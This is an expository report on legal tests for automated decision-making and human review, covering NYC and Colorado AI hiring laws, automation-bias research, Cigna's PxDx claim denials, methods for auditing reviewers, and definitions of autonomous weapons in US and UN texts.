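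The comparison of weights is the weak point. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score 40 percent, work experience 30 percent and education 30 percent. The score weighs the most, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer merges experience and education into one criterion, "background", worth 60 percent, the score no longer weighs the most, even though every candidate's total stays the same. The rule does not define "criterion", so it gives no clear reason to reject the merger. Equal weights would also avoid the audit, since the score would not weigh more than any other criterion. And many recruiters use no percentages, so nobody can say which criterion weighed most in their decisions.

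Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that New York City keeps no central collection of audits, that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's view that the law doesn't cover it, and that enforcement relies on complaints. Two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its own process. The vendor, who knows the most about the tool, has no duty to get it audited. The city asks people who complain to include the tool's name and type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never told her it used one.

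### What happened under Local Law 144

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

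The roughly 95 percent of employers for which the students found no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the score doesn't weigh enough in its decisions for the law to apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report somewhere the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation because she does not know whether the law applied. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

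The researchers' partners at Consumer Reports followed up by writing to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law did change some behaviour. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. A few employers said on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which would not be enough to escape the definition.

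Apart from the cost of an audit, the risk of a discrimination claim gives employers a reason to want to fall outside the law. The audits report impact ratios, which compare a tool's selection rate for one group with its rate for the most selected group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, a common warning sign in American discrimination law. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result risks a fine of up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day if it doesn't publish, and possibly a much larger discrimination claim if it does. Its lawyers might therefore prefer the fine, though they would certainly prefer to conclude that the law does not apply.

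This fits what the Californian critics said about businesses using human involvement to get around the law. However, the study can't show how many employers did so, for the same reason that it can't give a rate of violations.

The city's enforcement did not fill this gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a New York State Comptroller audit, published in December 2025, that covered the two years to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

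The second comparison is embarrassing for the department, but it concerns companies that had accepted that the law applied to them. Better checking of published audits would not uncover an employer that had decided the law did not apply to it. In its response to the Comptroller, the department promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. That is more promising, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how the recruiter uses the score. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, but the prediction is about the department's work in general.

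### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, covering systems that made an important decision about a person or were a "substantial factor" in one. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

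Colorado's replacement law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that the 2024 law will never take effect. The new act formally replaces the old text only on that January date, but this hardly matters in practice because, as Lowenstein Sandler reports, the state's attorney general has said he would not enforce the old law in the meantime. So no Colorado test has yet been applied to anyone. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new test too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

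The Colorado General Assembly's new wording, in *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines ADMT very widely, to include any technology that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan or health care. This means that the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome. The act lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways it might do so. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

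Colorado's threshold is much lower than New York's, since a score can come fourth in a list of criteria and still be more than trivial. The act excludes some products, such as calculators, spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, and tools used only to summarise or organise information for a person to review. A vendor could try to use this last exception by replacing a score with a summary that opens with the candidate's weaknesses. A related exception partly addresses this, since it covers summaries only if the system produces no ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

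The act also defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained, consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". This is stricter than California's text, but a good reviewer exempts the business in California, while Colorado only lets a person who receives an adverse decision ask for such a review afterwards, "to the extent commercially reasonable". A Colorado lender gains no exemption by having a reviewer, so it has no reason to invent one. It may still review decisions poorly, or refuse a review on the ground that it isn't commercially reasonable.

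How low the threshold is will depend on the attorney general's rules. An August draft offered a low and a high version of what counts as more than trivial, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). A later draft, dated 6 October, contained a presumption of material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the state to narrow the presumption to the wording of the statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules. A presumption would help applicants, because the company would have to show that the score did not matter.

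Enforcement looks limited, though. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the company 60 days to correct it before acting, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take less than half of one extra employee's time.

### One ranking tool under three definitions

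Suppose a retailer large enough to be covered by the CCPA advertises an office job and receives 400 applications. Its software ranks the applicants by predicted fit. A recruiter opens the top 20 files, interviews six people and hires one. The 380 applicants ranked below the top 20 get a rejection email.

This is the easiest case under New York's law, because a ranking is a simplified output, the law covers screening, and the employer considered nothing else about the 380 people whose files the recruiter never opened. Colorado's act would also apply, because it names ranking as a way of affecting the outcome. In California, the employer might argue that the recruiter was involved because she looked at the list and chose where to stop. That argument should fail for the 380, since she analysed no other information about them, although the agency's concession that reviewers need not look at everything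 could help the employer.

The results diverge once the employer changes how it uses the tool.

| How the employer uses the ranking | California | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter opens only the top 20 files | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| She clicks through all 400 in an hour and keeps the tool's order | Covered, but the employer can claim human involvement | Covered | Covered |
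| She reads all 400 properly and can depart from the ranking, which still weighs the most | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| She reads all 400 properly, and the ranking weighs a little less than experience | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

To avoid the Californian rules honestly, the employer has to pay someone to read 400 files, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each but benefits the applicants. To avoid New York's law, it may only have to rearrange its criteria on paper, which does nothing for them. In Colorado it would have to reduce the ranking to a trivial factor, which would leave little reason to keep paying for the software.

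Coverage also has different consequences in each place. In New York, the woman ranked 212th should have received notice that the employer would use a tool, and she can look up its bias audit, but she has no right to a different process. In California, she can ask how the tool arrived at its result. She may not be able to opt out, because the opt-out right has an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job and do so without unlawful discrimination. In Colorado, the employer has 30 days after rejecting her to explain what part the ranking played. She can then ask for a person to reconsider her application, but the job may well have gone to someone else by then.

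## How much does a human reviewer change in practice?

Legislators who choose a quality test assume that a competent reviewer with authority will usually notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers have studied that assumption since at least the 1990s, and most of their results cast doubt on it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveyed 41 policies. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined the word precisely. The conditions they suggested are close to the European and Californian ones, and Green argues that such conditions are either very hard to meet or do little to improve decisions.

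### Trusting the machine too much, or in the wrong places

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A person makes an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. They make a commission error when they follow the system's advice although it is wrong and they have evidence against it. Suppose the invented lender let its employee see whole files. He would make an omission error if he missed a forged payslip because the software hadn't flagged it. He would make a commission error if he confirmed a refusal although the payslips in the file clearly belonged to someone else.

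In a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). They found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about. Green says the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, and limited attention may be why.

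The opposite fault is selective distrust, where a person rejects the machine's advice in some cases, often the wrong ones. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges did more than rubber-stamp the algorithm's advice, and they had as much authority as any quality test could require, but Green concludes that their overrides typically did harm.

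Something similar may happen in hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms where managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. This is only a correlation, and managers with hard-to-fill jobs might make more exceptions. But it is a reason not to treat frequent disagreement with the machine as a sign of good judgment.

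### Experiments with experts

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, experts moved their estimate across the study's 25 percent threshold to the same side as the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38.

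The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 percent (38 of 560 cases). The 560 include every case in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, where this kind of mistake could not happen. The rate must therefore be higher among cases where a mistaken AI contradicted a correct expert, which are the ones that matter for a quality test. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger. The figures are only descriptive, because filtering left too little data for the statistical tests the researchers would have preferred.

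These experts also had the advantage of forming their own view before seeing the AI's, while the lender's employee sees "reject" first.

Randomised trials with doctors have had more mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several of them, reports that access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial, although the model did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat the model alone. A 2026 trial also found that AI helped doctors, but did not show that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone.

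In another experiment in the same review, clinicians given recommendations from a systematically biased AI made less accurate diagnoses, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. Advice from a system that is usually right can raise a doctor's average accuracy and still make her less accurate in the cases where it is wrong. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes both effects. An average improvement is a good reason to buy the software, but it doesn't show that the doctor can catch its errors.

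Explanations may help with some problems. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. The researchers measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is crude because it counts agreement with good recommendations as well as bad ones.

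### When review helps

Review seems to work better when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home because of neglect or abuse. Green acknowledges an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They may have been able to do so because they had information about the families that did not come from the tool. The lender's employee has only the score, so he could not do the same however conscientious he was.

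In experiments Green cites, results also improved when people committed to a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. But this requires a person to assess every case in full, which the lender presumably bought the software to avoid.

Evidence from recruitment suggests that time matters too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching the CV database themselves, AI matching, and a combination. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer outcomes. This is good evidence for letting recruiters find candidates themselves, but weaker evidence for having them approve a list that software has already made.

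A less time-consuming approach is to give reviewers fewer, well-chosen cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that estimates how much bias affected each hiring decision and ranks the most affected decisions first. The top 5 percent of decisions contained 55 percent of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while a random 5 percent contained 6 percent. To find half of these candidates, a reviewer would have to look at 1 percent of decisions using this ranking, compared with 32 percent if she chose cases by demographic group.

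These figures only show which cases would reach a reviewer, who might still approve them. The method also won't find mistakes unrelated to bias. But a reviewer with ten suspicious files a day has a much better chance of catching a mistake than one with 300 ordinary files.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled these reviews.

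Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular diagnoses. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), flagged claims that did not match the list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "We literally click and submit," one doctor told reporters. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, including 121,000 by a single doctor, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

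At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours.

The savings depended on fast reviews. A denial that went through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than a proper review would have cost. If the law had effectively required proper reviews, Cigna might well have kept paying for the test instead of hiring more doctors.

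Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have looked at the records, so speed alone does not explain the failure.

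Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna added that only "a small subset" of services went through PxDx.

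The number of wrong denials among the 300,000 is unknown. Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to Cigna about a group of denials, about 80 percent of which were overturned, as ProPublica later reported. But those were denials of requests for approval before treatment, which is a different process. Most PxDx denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies, but the doctors' signatures provide no evidence of whether they were.

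A Cigna reviewer who took more time found mistakes, by her own account. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who checked cases that nurses had prepared and found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient instead of the baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said her bosses told her to work faster and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job. Day had the competence and formal authority that quality tests require, but her employer rewarded speed.

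### What followed in court and in the legislature

Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. When patients sued in California, the company argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm to make the denials. The judge rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He found that the plain language of the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

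California law also already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge held that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, reasoning that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm. Neither the plan's promise nor this provision specified how carefully a doctor had to look, but the judge interpreted the requirement for a doctor's decision as requiring more than a signature.

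This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so it does not establish that Cigna broke the law. He dismissed the direct claims for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna provided evidence that the system had not processed their cases. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx was an "algorithm". Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial is due to begin on 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

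California passed Senate Bill 1120 without waiting for the courts. The governor signed it in September 2024, and it has applied since January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The older law mainly specified who could deny a request. The new text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), adds that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances.

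A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file clearly fails the law's requirement to consider each patient's file. The law also covers reviews after treatment, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that the patient has already had the test. But it sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds could claim to have considered it.

### Ninety-six seconds per case

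If the lender's employee spends a full eight-hour day on his 300 refusals without breaks, he has 96 seconds for each. That is 80 times as long as Cigna's doctors took, but still very little time to read an application, check the supporting documents and write down a reason. At five minutes per file, the lender would need slightly more than three employees to do his job.

Suppose a lender's software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 10 of them. The lender can truthfully say that a person reviewed every decision, even though 40 are still wrong.

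Even this is optimistic, because it assumes he never overturns a correct decision. If he overturns 1 percent of the 950 correct ones, he adds about nine or ten errors, which offset nearly all of his corrections.

| Software's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct decisions he wrongly overturns | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A fifth | None | 50 | 40 |
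| 5% | A fifth | 1% | 50 | About 50 |
| 1% | A fifth | 1% | 10 | About 18 |

In the last row, the same reviewer checks better software and makes the results considerably worse, because he has fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Green similarly points out that organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask people to check the predictions. A reviewer can still be worth having if he catches much more serious errors than he adds, or if he has information the software lacks.

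### Why a low override rate proves little

Counting how often reviewers overrule the software is an obvious way to check on them, but a low rate may mean either that they are idle or that they are careful and the software is good. Yet Green notes that some regulators' guidance would treat decisions as solely automated if people agreed with the system too often.

A reviewer's override rate, the share of refusals they overturn, does not show how many mistakes they missed. Suppose reviewers at two lenders each correctly overturn 10 of 1,000 refusals. If the software made 10 mistakes at the first lender and 50 at the second, the first reviewer caught them all and the second missed 40. Setting a target for the rate would not help, since a lender required to overturn 3 percent of refusals could choose them at random.

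Planting errors is a way to distinguish the two lenders. The lender, or preferably an outside auditor, adds to the reviewer's queue some cases the software is known to have got wrong, and counts how many the reviewer catches. The first lender's reviewer should catch nearly all of them, and the second lender's about a fifth. The result also gives an estimate of the total number of real errors, including those nobody noticed. If a reviewer catches a fifth of the planted errors and has found 10 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones in total.

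That estimate is only reliable if there are enough planted errors and they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A reviewer who catches 2 out of 10 might have a true catch rate of about 3 to 56 percent, while catching 10 out of 50 narrows the range to about 10 to 34 percent.

The auditor should choose the errors, because the lender would be tempted to choose easy ones. The test should also include some correct but odd-looking refusals, so a reviewer can't pass by overturning every odd one. The lender has to remove the planted cases before they lead to real letters or loans.

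This method works best for clear-cut mistakes, such as mixed-up files, a misread income or the wrong body part. It can't show whether a reviewer is right about a borderline loan applicant, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

### What a regulator could ask for

Companies could supply much of the necessary information without new technology. Cigna tracked its doctors' time in minutes and sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends studying decision time, correction rates, the severity of errors, and whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of people than for others.

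| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case, not just the average | Denials signed in batches | A file left open while the reviewer does something else |
| Information opened before the decision | A reviewer who saw only the score | Whether he understood what he opened |
| Overrides, with reasons and the groups affected | Selective distrust, or a reviewer who never disagrees | Errors that nobody noticed |
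| Planted errors caught | Roughly what share of clear mistakes gets through | Poor judgment in borderline cases |

A large employer could also withhold the machine's output from some reviewers at random. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), all candidates took an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. The hiring managers who later interviewed the candidates did not know which recruiters had seen it. An employer can use a comparison like this to find out how much the machine changes its recruiters' decisions and whether it improves them.

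The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) tells insurers to keep their tools open to inspection and to periodically review their performance, use and outcomes. It sets no minimum review time and does not ask insurers to report overrides or test their doctors. An inspector who followed this guidance closely could therefore learn a lot about the software but very little about the doctor who is supposed to make the decision.

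## When does a weapon count as autonomous?

In lending and insurance, a person's involvement may take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, and that person usually reviews a result the machine has already produced. Definitions of autonomous weapons, by contrast, depend mainly on who chose the target. Two especially detailed definitions are in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, and paragraph 25 of a report that a United Nations group of government experts adopted by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The directive binds only the department. Paragraph 25 doesn't bind anyone yet, but states with views as different as Austria's and Russia's have accepted its description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

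### The American categories

The Department of Defense issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version treats a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. The word "further" is there because somebody always activates the weapon. If a commander launches a drone and leaves it to find and attack a target, the drone is still autonomous even though the launch was a human decision.

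Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They count as autonomous because they can fire without that person's input.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator decides what to attack, the weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

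Baum and Laux call an operator who can only stop the weapon a switch, and one who must select its targets a gate. An operator who is only a switch does not make the weapon semi-autonomous, however well he does his job.

Under the directive, an operator may select a group of targets instead of a single target, but the group must be "discrete", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. Without this limit, an operator could select "enemy vehicles" and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

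### What the directive allows

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit the military from developing or using autonomous weapons, although officials have not confirmed publicly whether it has any. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they can do by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require a person "in the loop", meaning that the weapon waits for someone to select each target. News reports have often wrongly described the directive as a ban on autonomous weapons, or as a rule that a person must control each weapon manually.

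An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people.

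Classifying a weapon as autonomous therefore triggers the senior review but changes little else, because testing, legal review and the requirement of human judgment apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. A manufacturer whose drone counts as semi-autonomous saves time by avoiding two rounds of approval, but it gains much less than a European lender that escapes Article 22.

### "Can" and "is intended to"

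Under the two main American definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets alone, and semi-autonomous if the military "intends" it to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself, but always waits for an operator's approval because the military wants it to, seems to fit both.

Drones capable of operating as autonomous weapons may already exist. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) discusses the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission on their own. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. The article concludes that the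 military reportedly uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends on how the military intends to use it. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the military intends them to function autonomously. A drone with a planned autonomous mode needs the review, but a drone whose software could do the same things doesn't need it if nobody plans such a mode. The directive therefore works largely as a test of planned use, although its definition of an autonomous weapon reads like a test of capability.

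The department must document its finding that a weapon qualifies for an exemption, both before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify the weapon in ways that go beyond the exemption without specific approval. California imposes no comparable requirements on a lender that decides its own reviewer is good enough. However, the department is checking itself, and a later change of plan could turn the same hardware into an autonomous weapon.

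### An update on a 90-day deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as a way to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. The Pentagon had 90 days to make the update and must then review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

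Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it, so the definitions above are those of January 2023. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

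### Paragraph 25, piece by piece

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024, and delegations argued over its wording until the last week. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the resulting text in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 begins by defining a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sub-paragraphs A and B deal with targets and lethality, and C allows the description to be revised later.

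The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which some delegations found unclear. The new phrase means the parts of a weapon need not be in one machine. A drone with a camera, a computer on the ground and a missile launcher elsewhere could form a single autonomous weapon. Brazil and Pakistan supported the change on the understanding that the new phrase covered such systems.

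States disagreed more over the word "capable". India preferred "designed to", and China wanted to limit the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China worried that a device meant to illuminate or mark targets might kill someone in extreme circumstances and so count as a LAWS. Ireland thought a reference to design would create a loophole.

In den Bosch rejected China's wording. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 31 August meeting, he said that armies had often used weapons for purposes their designers had not planned. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. He added that designers' intentions are not always clear.

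Shortly before the group adopted the report, he read out the understandings on which it had worked. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that the description "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed" or on the system's primary function. He recorded that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and had not adopted them.

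These quotations come from unofficial automatic transcripts on a United Nations website, which contain obvious errors, so the wording may be slightly wrong. The Chair's statement is not part of paragraph 25, but he made it in a formal session, and only Turkey spoke when he invited comments. Turkey did not dispute his reading, though it put on record that it regards paragraph 25 as purely descriptive. A government that later argues for a test based on design will have to explain why it did not object then.

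The reference to loss of life is a compromise. Some states insisted that the description mention lethality because the group's mandate was about lethal weapons. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb in an attack but survived. Sub-paragraph B deals with this by specifying that a system capable of killing is not excluded just because a particular use only injures someone or destroys an object.

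Finally, the system must be able to do all this without intervention by an operator. A weapon that can fire on its own therefore meets the description even if a soldier is watching and could stop it. Paragraph 25 matches the American directive on this point. It is harder to say whether the people who planned the attack have already selected the target.

### Who determined the target

Under sub-paragraph A, a system can still fit the description if a person has programmed it with a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It does not fit if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

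Several delegations thought "specific group of targets" was too vague. Bangladesh feared that a system could still choose individual targets from a broad category, and preferred "group of specific targets". Austria and Switzerland were willing to drop the word "group". In den Bosch kept his wording but explained before adoption that the personnel must determine the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class, and the system works out which members to attack, the system remains a LAWS.

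With that explanation, paragraph 25 draws the line in nearly the same place as the directive, and it has a similar problem with borderline cases. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, the commander has selected a formation that no longer exists, and the drones are deciding which tanks were in it.

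Brazil and Ireland raised a more general version of this problem in Geneva. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates and the further it travels. Suppose an officer identifies a column of military trucks at nine in the morning and launches a weapon that reaches it at three. By then the trucks may be parked outside a hospital, or their crews may have surrendered. The weapon would be outside the description because the officer determined a specific group of targets, but the officer's judgment was about the situation at nine. Brazil proposed requiring the personnel to determine the circumstances of the attack as well.

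The Chair responded with a draft that required a person to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Turkey objected that it would classify many existing weapons as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), because a person chooses their target but the weapon's movement or software determines when it strikes. Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes, and India about cruise missiles.

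Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Brazil preferred this to the Chair's wording because it considered the situation more important than the exact time. The United States proposed "the timing of the attack". Bangladesh was willing to accept the British wording, and warned that a commander might satisfy a time requirement by authorising attacks within a broad window and leaving the system to choose when to strike. When In den Bosch read out the group's understandings later that week, he explained what a specific group of targets was but did not mention timing or circumstances.

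Turkey was right that the "moment" test was too strict, since it would have caught an ordinary guided missile a few seconds from its target. Singapore and India also replied to Brazil that paragraph 38 of the report already dealt with the duration and geographical limits of an attack. That answer is weaker, because paragraph 38 is about measures for the use of LAWS and so does not cover a weapon that sub-paragraph A has excluded.

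But the gap is smaller than it would be in privacy law. France pointed out that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, applies to every weapon whether or not it meets the description. The officer who launched the weapon at the trucks would still have to obey the rules protecting hospitals and surrendered soldiers.

### Three weapons under both definitions

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 |
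|---|---|---|
| A fire-and-forget missile that a crew launches at a tank it has picked | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside, because the crew determined the target |
| A loitering munition that hunts any vehicle of a certain type | Autonomous, senior review required | Inside |
| A ship's defence gun in automatic mode, with a sailor supervising | Operator-supervised autonomous, but exempt from senior review if it defends the crewed ship against incoming missiles | Probably inside |

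A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, so the crew can take cover or turn to another target. The directive lists it as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the crew can no longer correct them. For these, the directive relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. Those procedures don't guarantee this, so a missile that counts as semi-autonomous can still hit the wrong target.

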